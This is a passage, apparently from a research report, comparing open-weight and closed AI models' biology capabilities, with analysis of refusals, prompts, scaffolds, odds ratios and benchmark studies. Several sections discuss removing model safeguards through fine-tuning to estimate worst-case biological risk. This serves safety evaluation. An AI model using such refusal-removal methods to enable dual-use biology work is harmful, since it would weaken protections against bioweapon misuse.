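The comparison with o3 also remains valid, because it does not involve the open rivals. However, it favors gpt-oss, because the study describes no additional biology training for o3. OpenAI compared an open model trained close to its limit with a closed model that had only had its refusals removed. Since fine-tuned gpt-oss scored lower on three of the four internal tests despite this advantage, o3 was very probably more capable on those three. The tie on SecureBio's tests is harder to interpret, because equal training might have put o3 ahead there too.

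All of this concerns marginal risk, which is the risk that one release adds beyond that of the models people can already get. Wallace and colleagues warn that marginal risk alone is a poor guide over time, because a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could take open models past a dangerous level.

### Tests of the 2026 models

In mid-2025, *The Safety Gap Toolkit* reported no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested the dangerous capabilities of their open models with the safeguards removed. In its later report on the Code World Model, Meta said it left out malicious fine-tuning because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. That assumption is reasonable for a novice working alone, but not for a funded group. Even a novice may be able to download a version that someone else has already altered.

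Meta released Muse Glimmer, a small open-weight model designed to run on consumer hardware, in August 2026. Its model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* (meta-models, Hugging Face), lists its chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower. The card includes benchmark scores but doesn't describe a version with its refusals removed or any further training on biology. It refers readers to a separate report on a related model, Muse Spark, for the methods, so the card alone doesn't rule out that such a test was run.

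Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, a copy of the card, gives all the biology scores as percentages. Meta argues that the model is unlikely to enable new threats because it is less capable than larger open models such as Kimi K3.

| Test | Muse Glimmer | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 41.5 | 58.9 | 17.4 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 37.0 | 48.0 | 11.0 |
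| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 52.3 | 59.6 | 7.3 |
| WMDP-Bio | 86.5 | 89.1 | 2.6 |
| ProtocolQA | 80.2 | 81.9 | 1.7 |

Meta's argument holds against an attacker who alters both models only if Muse Glimmer still doesn't outscore Kimi K3 afterward. That seems fairly safe to assume for molecular biology, where Kimi K3 leads by over 17 points, but is much less safe for ProtocolQA, where it leads by under 2 points.

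Muse Glimmer may also have more to gain, because it refuses more. In Reflection AI's tests it refused 77.1 percent of the high-risk prompts from BioTIER, the most of 13 open models. Beam and gpt-oss-120B followed at 64.6 and 61.3 percent, and the other ten, including Kimi K3, refused at most 35.9 percent. Meta's card gives no refusal rates for its biology tests, so a reader can't tell how much refusals lowered Muse Glimmer's scores. If refusals counted as wrong on ProtocolQA, their effect there was limited, because Muse Glimmer scored 80.2 percent and so can't have refused more than 19.8 percent of the questions.

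Reflection AI's own comparison covers GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Muse Glimmer. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes running every model at its recommended settings and highest reasoning effort, but its biology protocol includes no step to remove refusals or train the models further. Beam's size makes such a step harder for outsiders. It has 501 billion parameters, while FAR.AI's toolkit could alter models of up to roughly 300 billion on the researchers' hardware.

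One of Reflection AI's results is hard to interpret without an altered version of the model. The company gave 20 people without a scientific education five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. Ten worked with Beam and ten with Kimi K3, and a specialist graded the plans against a rubric. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3. Most participants in both groups scored zero, and one person's score of 56 made up about 85 percent of the Kimi group's total, so the difference could easily be chance. Reflection AI nonetheless calls it evidence of a slight safety advantage for Beam.

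Even if the difference were real, Beam's refusals would be at least as plausible an explanation as a lack of knowledge. In the same report, Beam scored 61 percent on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test and Kimi K3 scored 60. Anyone who downloads Beam can try to remove its refusals. A third group working with Beam with its refusals removed would have shown how much of the difference came from them.

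Reflection AI's comparison includes as-released scores for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 but no worst-case estimates, and it omits Mistral Large 4. The models' developers may have run tests like OpenAI's themselves, so worst-case estimates may exist elsewhere. Comparing these as-released scores with those of a helpful-only closed model leaves out whatever the open models would gain from removal of refusals, a browser and further training.

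## How much do prompts, tools and computing budget change the gap?

A model that answers every question can still score below its ability if the prompt suits it badly, the model has no way to look things up, or the evaluator stops it too early. Some of these choices barely affect a score, while others change it by 50 points, and the same change can help one model more than another.

### Prompts, precision and hosting

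In its mathematics tests of the open-weight GLM-5.2, CAISI used a prompt from the model's developer, Z.ai, for three sets of competition problems. The prompt is an instruction to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level, each on a labelled line. Scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. CAISI doesn't explain the difference, but some of it may come from marking, since a grader can find an answer more easily on a labelled line.

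The prompt's effect is large compared with the differences between the models. With the prompt, GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed model by 0.9 to 2.2 points on the three sets. Without it, GLM-5.2 would have trailed by about 6 to 12 points if its score had fallen by 5 to 10 percent and the closed models' scores had not changed. An evaluator who used a generic prompt for every model could therefore have reported a gap several times too large. CAISI doesn't say how much the closed models would have gained from prompts written for them, and the effect could be larger or smaller in biology.

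Anyone who runs an open model also has to choose its numerical precision. Rounding each weight from 16 bits to 8 halves the memory the weights need, but can make the model less accurate. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at 8 bits because Z.ai seems to serve that version to users. Rounding or a configuration error can lower a model's scores, so CAISI checked its setup by reproducing Z.ai's own results on GPQA Diamond and a mathematics test.

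CAISI warns that results from Z.ai's API or other hosts may differ from its own, especially in tests of safeguards. Kimi K2.6's 95 percent refusal rate through an unnamed host may be an example of this. A host could also affect accuracy, for instance by rounding the weights more heavily or cutting off long answers.

### Reasoning effort and repeated attempts

Many models have a setting that controls how much computation they spend on a question. In its notes on the August 2026 release of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI says it tests capabilities at maximum reasoning effort to get an upper bound. It runs safety tests, such as those for disallowed content, at the lowest setting it offers, because that covers most usage. Because the settings differ, readers shouldn't use a refusal rate from the safety tests to correct a score from the capability tests.

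A model can also work on the same question several times in parallel. OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, with a setting that uses parallel computation. If GPT-5.2 Pro relates to GPT-5.2 in the same way, the 7-point difference between their refusal-corrected scores on World-Class Biology is a rough estimate of the gain from the extra computation. This estimate is uncertain because SecureBio gives a margin of 3.8 points for the Pro score. If that margin is a standard error, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 15 points.

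Repeated attempts don't always help. Wallace and colleagues tried taking the most common of several answers on the tacit knowledge and troubleshooting tests, and it did not raise gpt-oss's scores. Voting reduces random errors but reinforces consistent ones. Suppose a question has one tempting wrong answer. If the model picks the right answer 60 percent of the time, the majority of nine attempts will be right 73 percent of the time. If it picks the right answer 40 percent of the time, the majority will be right 27 percent of the time. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds of question, the model would score 50 percent on average with or without voting.

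Evaluators sometimes count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>.

A model that succeeds on 50 percent of attempts and one that succeeds on 20 percent are 30 points apart when each gets one attempt. If each gets ten independent attempts and needs only one success, they score 99.9 and 89.3 percent, about 11 points apart. Counting any success makes sense for tasks where the user can recognise one, such as writing a program that either runs or crashes. It is less suitable for laboratory troubleshooting, because a novice with ten different suggestions may not know which one is right.

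### Scaffolds

A scaffold may make little difference on a test of knowledge. SecureBio ran GPT-5.6 Sol on World-Class Biology in Codex, OpenAI's scaffold for coding agents, and reports a score of 68 percent. The model also scored about 68 percent without Codex.

The scaffold probably matters more when a model has to carry out a task. For ABC-Bench, SecureBio ran every model in the same simple scaffold, ReAct, in which the model reasons, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats. GPT-5.5 showed strong biological reasoning but sometimes made simple mistakes with the tools, such as submitting a Python script with faulty indentation. A scaffold that checked each script before accepting it might have prevented some of these mistakes.

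Budgets also differ between evaluators. CAISI says its scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores, probably because of its system prompt, scaffold and budget of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. CAISI allowed 500,000 tokens per task, counting output in full and input at a discount. A fixed limit disadvantages a model that needs more tokens to reach the same answer.

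Tools help only if the model can use them. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, RAND, 2026) tested seven agents and found that they could manage initial interactions with specialised biological tools. It recommends targeted tests of whether agents can also produce designs.

### BioStudyBench, with and without tools

*BioStudyBench* (Li, Karim and Gensbigler, 2026) measured how much data and tools help eight recent models, four closed and four open-weight. Its 25 tasks come from biomedical studies first published between July and September 2026, after the knowledge cutoff each model's developer reports. One task is to estimate how common urinary incontinence is in the United States, and another is to determine whether blood magnesium is associated with depression.

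In the main condition, the agent gets a question and the name of a public data source. It must download, prepare and analyse the data, then report the result in a fixed format, within 300 turns and 90 minutes. It can use a command line, Python and a literature search that returns only records from before its cutoff. In the other condition, it has no data or tools and must guess the answer from what it already knows.

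A run passes if its main estimate falls within the original paper's 95 percent confidence interval. For a finding reported only as an association, the direction and statistical significance must match the paper's. A pass therefore shows agreement with the paper but doesn't prove the agent's method was sound. Li and colleagues ran each model three times per task in each condition. The table shows the percentage of runs that passed, and the gains and averages are calculated from those results.

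| Model | Weights | No data or tools | With data and tools | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | closed | 50.7 | 94.7 | 44.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | closed | 40.0 | 94.7 | 54.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | closed | 46.7 | 93.3 | 46.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | closed | 24.0 | 74.7 | 50.7 |
| GLM 5.3 | open | 26.7 | 81.3 | 54.7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | open | 25.3 | 76.0 | 50.7 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | open | 26.7 | 66.7 | 40.0 |
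| Qwen3.8 27B | open | 24.0 | 56.0 | 32.0 |
| Closed average | | 40.3 | 89.3 | 49.0 |
| Open average | | 25.7 | 70.0 | 44.3 |

The closed models' average lead grew from about 15 points without tools to 19 with them, but this increase depends on including the weakest model on each side (GPT-6 Luna and Qwen3.8 27B). Without those two, the lead is 19.6 points in both conditions. The two scored the same without tools, when both were guessing, but Luna gained much more from the tools.

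Comparing only the best models gives a third answer, which is that tools seem to narrow the gap. GPT-6 Astra led GLM 5.3 by 24 points without tools and by 13 points with them.

### Points and odds

The apparent narrowing is partly a ceiling effect. With tools, Astra passed 71 of 75 runs, so it could gain at most about 5 more percentage points. A weaker model has more room to gain, which can by itself narrow the gap in scores.

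This affects odds less. A model that passes 80 percent of the time has odds of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. An odds ratio divides one model's odds by the other's.

| | GPT-6 Astra: odds | GLM 5.3: odds | Lead in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No data or tools | 1.03 | 0.36 | 24.0 | 2.8 |
| With data and tools | 17.8 | 4.4 | 13.3 | 4.1 |

With tools, Astra's lead is therefore smaller in points but larger in odds. The ratio of failure rates also rises with tools, as GLM 5.3 failed about 1.5 times as often as Astra without them and 3.5 times as often with them.

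CAISI uses odds to put results from many tests on one scale. In its simple form of item response theory, for a model of ability θ and a question of difficulty δ,

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ − δ)</sup>).

The odds of success are then e<sup>θ − δ</sup>. Dividing one model's odds by another's on the same question cancels the difficulty, δ, so the ratio depends only on the two models' abilities, θ. An odds ratio of 4 could appear as a gap of 30 percentage points on hard questions (50 against 20 percent), 12 on easy ones (95 against 83 percent) or 3 on very easy ones (99 against 96 percent). On CAISI's charts, where 400 points mean a tenfold difference in odds, ratios of 2.8 and 4.1 would be about 180 and 240 points.

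An odds ratio is therefore usually better for comparing gaps across tests of different difficulty, while a gap in points better shows how much more often a user would succeed with one model than with the other on these tasks.

Odds ratios are less reliable when success rates are close to 100%, because they then depend on a few failures. Astra failed four of its 75 runs with tools, which gave an odds ratio of 4.1. If it had failed only two, the ratio would have been 8.4.

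Readers can also easily mistake an odds ratio for a ratio of accuracies. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who could use language models with novices who had only the internet. The paper describes the first group as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Accuracy was about 5 percent for the internet-only group and just over 17 percent for the group with language models, or roughly 3.5 times as high.

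### How much can 25 tasks show?

With 25 tasks, passing one more task in every run raises a model's score by 4 points. Li and colleagues report how much each score varied across the three repeats, but this doesn't show how much the results would change with a different set of tasks.

Treating each score as coming from 25 independent tasks gives a rough 95 percent confidence interval of about −4 to 31 points for Astra's 13-point lead with tools, and about 0.5 to 30 for the odds ratio of 4.1. These intervals are probably too wide, because both models worked on the same tasks and had three tries at each. Results for each task would allow a better estimate. Even much narrower intervals could not show whether the odds ratio really rose from 2.8 to 4.1. The results are better evidence that the strongest closed models lead on these tasks than that tools change the gap.

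How Li and colleagues chose the tasks also affects the comparison without tools. They had another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Sol, guess the findings of 2,131 candidate papers from the research questions alone. Where the papers had found an effect, GPT-6 Sol guessed its direction and significance correctly 83 percent of the time. They were then less likely to choose findings that it had guessed correctly. If GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Luna tend to make the same guesses as GPT-6 Sol, this selection lowered their scores without tools more than it lowered other models' scores.

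The closed models have more recent knowledge cutoffs, between March and June 2026, compared with September 2025 to January 2026 for the open models. All the papers came out after these cutoffs, but newer background knowledge might still help a model guess.

Refusals probably had little effect on the results. Li and colleagues don't mention them or describe any removal of safeguards. They count a run without a scored answer as a failure, so a refusal would lower the score. The tasks use health surveys, death records, genetic data and reports of drug side effects, which seem unlikely to trigger many safeguards. With tools, Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 failed only 5 to 7 percent of runs, so they can't have refused more than that. GPT-6 Luna failed 25 percent, so it could have refused more often. But in the one Luna failure that Li and colleagues quote, the model couldn't get the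 data and declined to invent a number.

Without tools, every closed model failed about half its runs or more, so these scores can't be used to set a useful upper limit on how often the models refused. If closed models did decline to guess in some runs, the scores understate their lead without tools.

Some failures came from the answer format. On the magnesium task, GLM 5.3 calculated almost the same estimate as the paper and correctly concluded that there was no significant association. But it entered "negative" in the field for the direction of the effect, so the run failed. A clearer form might have raised its score, though other models may have lost marks in the same way.

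### Different scores on the same virology test

In April 2026, SecureBio reported that GPT-5.5 had scored 52.0 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test, more than any other model it had tested. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gives a range of 55 to 61 percent for "the latest models". The two reports could both be correct, because SecureBio compared GPT-5.5 only with models it had tested itself.

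The February study by Zhang and colleagues is probably not the source of this range, although the article gives the range just after a result from that study. The study's participants mostly had models from 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, and o3 had scored only 43.8 percent when the test was new. The article doesn't identify the models behind the range, the questions they answered or the scoring rule.

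The top of the range may come from xAI. It matches the 61.0 percent that the results site LLM Stats lists for Grok-4.1 Thinking, the only model in its *Virology Capabilities Test* table, though the match doesn't prove that xAI is the source.

Even for a single model, the choice of questions could produce a difference this large. SecureBio's 52.0 percent covers the full test, including the questions with images. Zhang and colleagues gave their participants only 60 questions. A model that would correctly answer 52 percent of a very large set of similar questions would usually score between 39 and 65 percent on 60 chosen at random. On the 101 text-only questions that Meta used for its Code World Model, the range would be about 42 to 62 percent, even if questions with and without images were equally hard.

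The scoring rule also affects the results. SecureBio and Zhang and colleagues counted only fully correct answers, so an evaluator who gave partial credit would get higher scores. Changes to the code that runs the test can move a score by a few points, as Anthropic's update did.

The higher scores most likely come from different models, different questions or both, but the published details are not enough to confirm this. The discrepancy is large enough to distort a comparison with an open model. Meta's model card for Muse Glimmer lists Kimi K3 at 48 percent on this test, which is 4 points below SecureBio's figure for GPT-5.5 and 13 points below the top of the newspaper's range. Either gap could be misleading because the scores come from different evaluators.

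Unequal conditions also affect comparisons with people on this test. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with language models scored 27.7 percent, and experts without them scored 22.2 percent. But the novices had up to 90 minutes per question, while the experts had 15 to 30. Some of the novices' lead may therefore come from the extra time.

### Who benefits from a standard set-up?

Developers may have trained some models to work in a particular scaffold, so running every model in the same one may put some at a disadvantage. A closed model trained to work in Codex might do worse in ReAct, which would make the gap look too small. An open model trained for a scaffold other than ReAct could lose just as much or more.

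Developers of closed models can help evaluators set them up well. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave it a guide on how outside assessors should set up Codex. OpenAI also gave SecureBio suggestions for getting the best results from the model, although SecureBio kept control of its methods. Anyone testing a downloaded model without its developer's help has to rely on public instructions. CAISI followed Z.ai's recommended settings for GLM-5.2, but evaluators who don't look for such instructions could easily underestimate an open model.

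An evaluator's familiarity with a model probably has a similar effect. An evaluator who knows how a model normally behaves is more likely to notice and fix a failing prompt or tool. With an unfamiliar model, the same failure may look like a lack of ability. Evaluators who mostly test closed models would therefore tend to overestimate the gap, though none of these studies measured the effect directly.

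The bias can also favour an open model when its own developer runs the test. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on CAISI's private software test, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. Z.ai may have known better how to get good results from its model, in which case its higher estimate would reflect real ability. Questions from public tests may also have been in GLM-5.2's training data, and memorised answers would not show real ability.

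### Has the model reached its ceiling?

A model whose score stops rising under one method hasn't necessarily reached its limit. Voting didn't raise gpt-oss's biology scores, but removing its refusals and adding a browser did. Getting the same score in repeated runs doesn't establish a limit either. In Li and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3.8 27B scored exactly 24 percent in all three runs without tools, then averaged 56 percent with them.

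Human users don't reliably get the best performance a model can give, either. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outscored novices using models. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, models alone scored 49.2 percent, compared with 25.3 percent for novices with access to models. These novices evidently failed to get, or to recognise, many of the answers models could give.

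People can sometimes improve on a model's score. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, novices with models scored 27.8 percent, while the best model alone scored 21.1 percent. This result is less certain because a few participants found some of the questions online and Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data for that test early.

Knowing how to use a model may matter more than using it often. *Hindustan Times* describes a trial by the non-profit Active Site in which 153 people with little biology experience attempted laboratory tasks. Participants who relied heavily on chatbots did no better than those who used them sparingly. The trial's paper, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), suggests that participants may have lacked the prompting skill to use the models effectively, even after four hours of training. A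 benchmark run by specialists could therefore overstate how much an open or closed model would help a novice, while still understating how much it could help a skilled user.

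## How large is the measured gap in biology?

The best-known estimates put open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones, but those estimates measure general ability or cybersecurity. In biology, the few comparisons with published scores range from a slight lead for the open model to a deficit of more than 20 points. The gap depends on the test and on which closed model the evaluator chose.

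### How a score becomes a number of months

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), shows the usual method for measuring how far open models lag behind closed ones. AISI gave both kinds of model the same hacking tasks, looked for a closed model that had done about as well as the open one, and counted the months between their releases. On 70 short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2, from June 2026, performed like Claude Opus 4.6, from February, a lag of four months. On a simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, a lag of almost seven months. AISI had previously measured lags of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

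The lag is the age of the closed model that an open model has just matched. AISI treats it as time for defenders to prepare using the best closed systems before anyone can download something similar, but it doesn't show how long open models will take to match today's best. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI says its results do not predict whether open models will repeat them. If no open model matches Mythos Preview until April 2027, the lag will then be twelve months, whatever AISI measured in the summer of 2026.

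Another way to get a lag is to divide the gap in ability by the speed at which closed models improve:

lag in months = gap in ability ÷ closed models' progress per month.

If an open model trails the best closed model by 100 points on some scale, it is three months behind when the closed model gains 33 points a month and about six months behind when the closed model gains 17. Two fields can therefore have the same gap in ability but very different lags. Faster progress by closed models also shortens the lag for a given gap, so the gap in hacking ability may not have narrowed as much as AISI's lag figure did.

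AISI thinks its set-up slightly underestimates open models, because it made no special effort to improve their performance. It also gave every model the same token limit, which favours expensive models if the user's main constraint is money. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task at list prices and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. A user with a fixed budget could run DeepSeek about 45 times for the price of one Opus run, and might find a smaller gap between them.

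### CAISI's ability scale

A lag measured on one test can depend heavily on the choice of test. CAISI instead estimates a single ability for each language model by fitting the item response model described earlier to results from 35 language models on 15 benchmarks. This method can also estimate missing results. For example, CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on only part of one set of hacking challenges and used those answers to estimate its score on the whole set.

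Since 400 points on CAISI's scale mean a tenfold difference in odds, a difference in ability, θ, converts to points as follows:

difference in points = 400 × log<sub>10</sub>(odds ratio) ≈ 174 × difference in θ.

A model 100 points ahead has about 1.8 times the odds of solving any given question, and one 200 points ahead has about 3.2 times the odds.

CAISI plots these abilities against release dates. GLM-5.2 matches GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released six months earlier. On a separate scale for cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 matches Opus 4.6. This result agrees with the four-month gap AISI found on short tasks. However, CAISI draws its trend lines for the United States and China, and a closed Chinese model would count towards the Chinese line. The distance between the lines is therefore not strictly a gap between open and closed models.

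The next table shows GLM-5.2's deficit on six tests, converted to the same scale, with rough 95 percent margins. The conversions are calculated from CAISI's scores and treat each score as a success rate on equally hard questions. If the questions vary a lot in difficulty, the true differences in ability are larger.

| Test | Subject | Best closed model, percent | GLM-5.2, percent | Lead in percentage points | Lead on CAISI's scale |
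|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench | rewriting software | 80.1 | 41.7 | 38.4 | 300 ± 80 |
| ExploitBench | hacking | 57.2 | 21.4 | 35.8 | 280 ± 25 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond | hacking | 70.5 | 39.3 | 31.2 | 230 ± 60 |
| SWE-bench Verified | software repair | 89.6 | 75.3 | 14.3 | 180 ± 65 |
| GPQA Diamond | science | 95.5 | 91.4 | 4.1 | 120 ± 150 |
| FrontierScience | science | 83.0 | 74.5 | 8.5 | 90 ± 85 |

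GLM-5.2's lag was shorter in cybersecurity (four months) than overall (six months), yet its cybersecurity deficits are among the largest in the table. Both can be true because the lag is measured against Opus 4.6, while the deficits are measured against the best closed models CAISI tested, which had improved sharply since Opus 4.6.

None of this gives a figure for biology. The simple item response model assumes that AI models differ in only one ability, so one that is unusually good at biology and poor at mathematics gets a single number in between. Because no current benchmark is devoted to biology, CAISI's number would mostly reflect other subjects.

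### What refusals do on this scale

Suppose a closed model would solve 70 percent of a test but refuses 35 percent of the questions, and the refused questions are as hard as the rest. If refusals count as wrong, it scores 0.65 × 70 = 45.5 percent. Its odds of answering correctly fall from 0.7 / 0.3 = 2.33 to 0.455 / 0.545 = 0.83, a factor of 2.8. That is about 180 points, as much as GLM-5.2's whole deficit in software repair.

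An open model that solves 60 percent and refuses nothing would truly be about 75 points behind the closed model, but its measured score would be about 100 points higher. If closed models gained 400 points a year (an invented rate), the evaluator would put the open model three months ahead when it was actually a little over two months behind.

The same refusal rate lowers a stronger model's score more. At a 35 percent refusal rate, a model that would otherwise solve 30 percent of the questions loses about 100 points (about 11 percentage points), and one that would otherwise solve 95 percent loses about 430 (about 33 percentage points). An index built from raw scores would therefore underrate the most capable closed models the most, and could show open models catching up just because closed models had improved while refusing as often as before.

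This probably had little effect on CAISI's ability estimates, because CAISI tested the American models with their filters off and few of its capability questions involve dangerous biology. It could badly distort a similar index based on biology tests run on the models' public versions.

### The borrowed figure of four months

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, published the estimate *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*. The BioTIER paper on biological risk, by Marshall and colleagues, lists it as a reference. The estimate is based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmarks from many subjects into one score. Applying the four-month figure to biological weapons therefore assumes that open models are as far behind in biology as they are in general.

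That may be roughly right, but there are reasons for doubt. A developer can remove biology from an open model's training data, as OpenAI partly did with gpt-oss, although this seems to have weakened the model only slightly. CAISI's results also show that the gap varies between subjects. It could be smaller in biology than elsewhere if biology tests mainly measure knowledge of published papers, which every developer can collect, or larger if they require long chains of work with tools.

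Epoch's four months and the four months that CAISI and AISI found in cybersecurity measure different things, so one does not confirm the other. CAISI's general estimate for GLM-5.2 is six months. AISI tested only cybersecurity and warns readers not to draw conclusions about other capabilities from its tests. Its range of four to seven months is therefore no better supported as an estimate for biology than Epoch's figure.

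The difference between a four-month gap and an eight-month gap could matter a good deal to someone planning defences. A DNA supplier that wants to improve its order screening before open models reach a certain level of ability needs an estimate for that ability, which a general index can't provide.

### SaferAI's test of GLM-5.2

The non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which relays a TechCrunch report. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark on it.

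The Next Web gives no scores, describes the gap in both fields as "a few months", and doesn't say whether Opus 4.7 finished the biology tasks. In public testing, Opus 4.7 refused over 95 percent of the BioTIER prompts that Marshall and colleagues think models should refuse. If SaferAI used the public version and its biology tasks resembled those prompts, it had very few Opus answers to compare with GLM-5.2's. Most of the evidence about the gap would then come from GPT-5.5, which refused about two thirds of the same BioTIER prompts in May.

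If SaferAI marked refusals as wrong, GLM-5.2 is more than a few months behind in biology. If it left refused tasks out, the true gap could be larger or smaller than that.

GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's biology tasks, although it refused about a third of the high-risk BioTIER prompts. CAISI found a similar contrast in cybersecurity. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests with a plainly malicious or unauthorised purpose, but it never refused to write working attacks when the task came without such a purpose. SaferAI's tasks probably had no stated harmful purpose either. If so, GLM-5.2 lost no marks to refusals, and any distortion from refusals is in the closed models' scores.

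GPT-5.5 was released in April 2026 and GLM-5.2 in mid-June, so GLM-5.2 would have been only about two months behind if it had equalled GPT-5.5. If "a few months behind" means a longer lag, GLM-5.2 matched an older closed model instead. The Next Web's headline about open-weight AI catching the frontier therefore goes further than SaferAI's finding.

### RAND's study

In an interview published by RAND, Steph Guerra says her team evaluated "a few different open-weight models" and found their capabilities "quite comparable to those of frontier models". The interview does not name the models or tests, or give any scores.

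"Quite comparable" could describe CAISI's 4-point gap on GPQA Diamond, and some people would use it for a 10-point gap. Guerra's team removed the safeguards from open models, but it is unclear from the interview whether the capability comparison used these altered models or what access the team had to closed ones. If the team compared altered open models with public closed ones, the closed models' refusals would have made the gap look smaller than it was. A similar result against helpful-only closed models would be much stronger evidence of parity.

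Guerra's remark is still informative because she had seen the results, but it can't be used to estimate the gap in points or months. RAND's paper by Paskov and colleagues doesn't give an estimate either, because it reviews how developers evaluate open models and is not the study Guerra describes. Guerra also stresses that getting information from a model is one small step towards an attack, and she calls tests like her team's "snapshots".

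### SecureBio's tests

SecureBio's public dashboard could provide the missing estimate of lag in biology. It covers more than three years of models from nine companies on over a dozen measures, including the Virology Capabilities Test and ABC-Bench. Its Bio Capabilities Index uses the same method as Epoch's general index. Readers can use such an index to look up when a closed model first reached an open model's level in biology, instead of borrowing a figure from another field.

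The answer depends on how the index treats refusals and which version of each closed model it includes. SecureBio's announcement of the dashboard doesn't explain either. GPT-5.5 was tested with filters off. If other closed models were tested with filters on, some of the apparent progress between them and GPT-5.5 would come from the difference in filters.

The announcement gives no individual scores, but other developers have run SecureBio's tests on open models. The table compares their results for Kimi K3, one of the strongest open models, with those SecureBio reported for GPT-5.5. Kimi K3's score on World-Class Biology comes from the *Beam Model Technical Report*, and its other scores come from Meta's card for Muse Glimmer. All scores are percentages, and a minus sign means that Kimi K3 leads.

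| Test | GPT-5.5, filter off | Kimi K3 | GPT-5.5's lead in points | Lead on CAISI's scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World-Class Biology | 53.2 | 47.9 | 5.3 | 37 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 64.7 | 59.6 | 5.1 | 38 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 52.0 | 48.0 | 4.0 | 28 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 56.2 | 58.9 | −2.7 | −19 |

These differences are small. On the virology test, chance alone could move the gap by about 8 points in either direction if the two scores were independent. Moonshot AI had said it would release Kimi K3's weights at the end of July 2026, about three months after OpenAI released GPT-5.5. If the two models are about equally good at biology, Kimi K3 was about three months behind GPT-5.5.

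But the scores come from different evaluators, who used different graders and may have used different question sets and settings. In its Beam report, Reflection AI used three of the models it compared (Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss-120B) to grade the written answers in World-Class Biology. A model may give higher grades to answers written in its own style, which would help Kimi K3 if it writes like its predecessor, Kimi K2.6. Reflection AI ran each model three times on every question, which reduces random variation but not this bias.

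GPT-5.5 was also no longer the best closed model by the time Kimi K3 came out. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 scored 59 percent on the virology test, 11 points above Kimi K3. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68 percent on World-Class Biology, 20 points above Kimi K3. The 20-point gap is probably an overestimate, because SecureBio seems to have run the test differently for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Kimi K3 might also have scored higher if tested that way.

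Refusals make it hard to estimate a lag from even one of these tests. On World-Class Biology, GPT-5.2, from December 2025, scored about 47 percent with refusals marked as wrong and 56 percent with them left out. Kimi K3, an open model, scored 47.9 percent. If refusals count as wrong, it had already passed GPT-5.2 and was less than about seven and a half months behind. If they are left out, it had not yet caught up and was further behind than that, unless it had also refused many questions. On the molecular biology test, however, Kimi K3 outscored GPT-5.5, which was only three months old.

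### The estimates side by side

The last column gives the likely error in the measured gap. "Too small" means the closed models' true lead is probably larger than the evaluators found.

| Comparison | Versions tested | Effort made | Result | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues, o3 and gpt-oss | closed helpful-only; open with refusals removed and biology training | far more for the open model | about level on SecureBio's tests; o3 ahead on three of four others | too small |
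| Liu and colleagues, DNA fragment design | both with safeguards; neither refused | same scaffold | Gemini 3.1 Pro 18 points ahead of Qwen3.5 | too small if the closed models that often refused are stronger |
| Cai and colleagues, protein-design workflow | both with safeguards | ten attempts per task | two best closed models ahead on most tasks | unclear: seven closed models refused everything, and two open models often stopped early |
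| Li and colleagues, biomedical data analysis | no removal of safeguards described | same tools and time limit | GPT-6 Astra 13 points ahead of GLM 5.3 | unclear, probably small |
| GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3 on SecureBio's tests | closed with filter off; open as released | different evaluators | from 3 points behind to 5 ahead | unclear |
| SaferAI, GLM-5.2 | closed models with at least some refusals | not stated in press accounts | open model a few months behind | too small if refusals counted as wrong |
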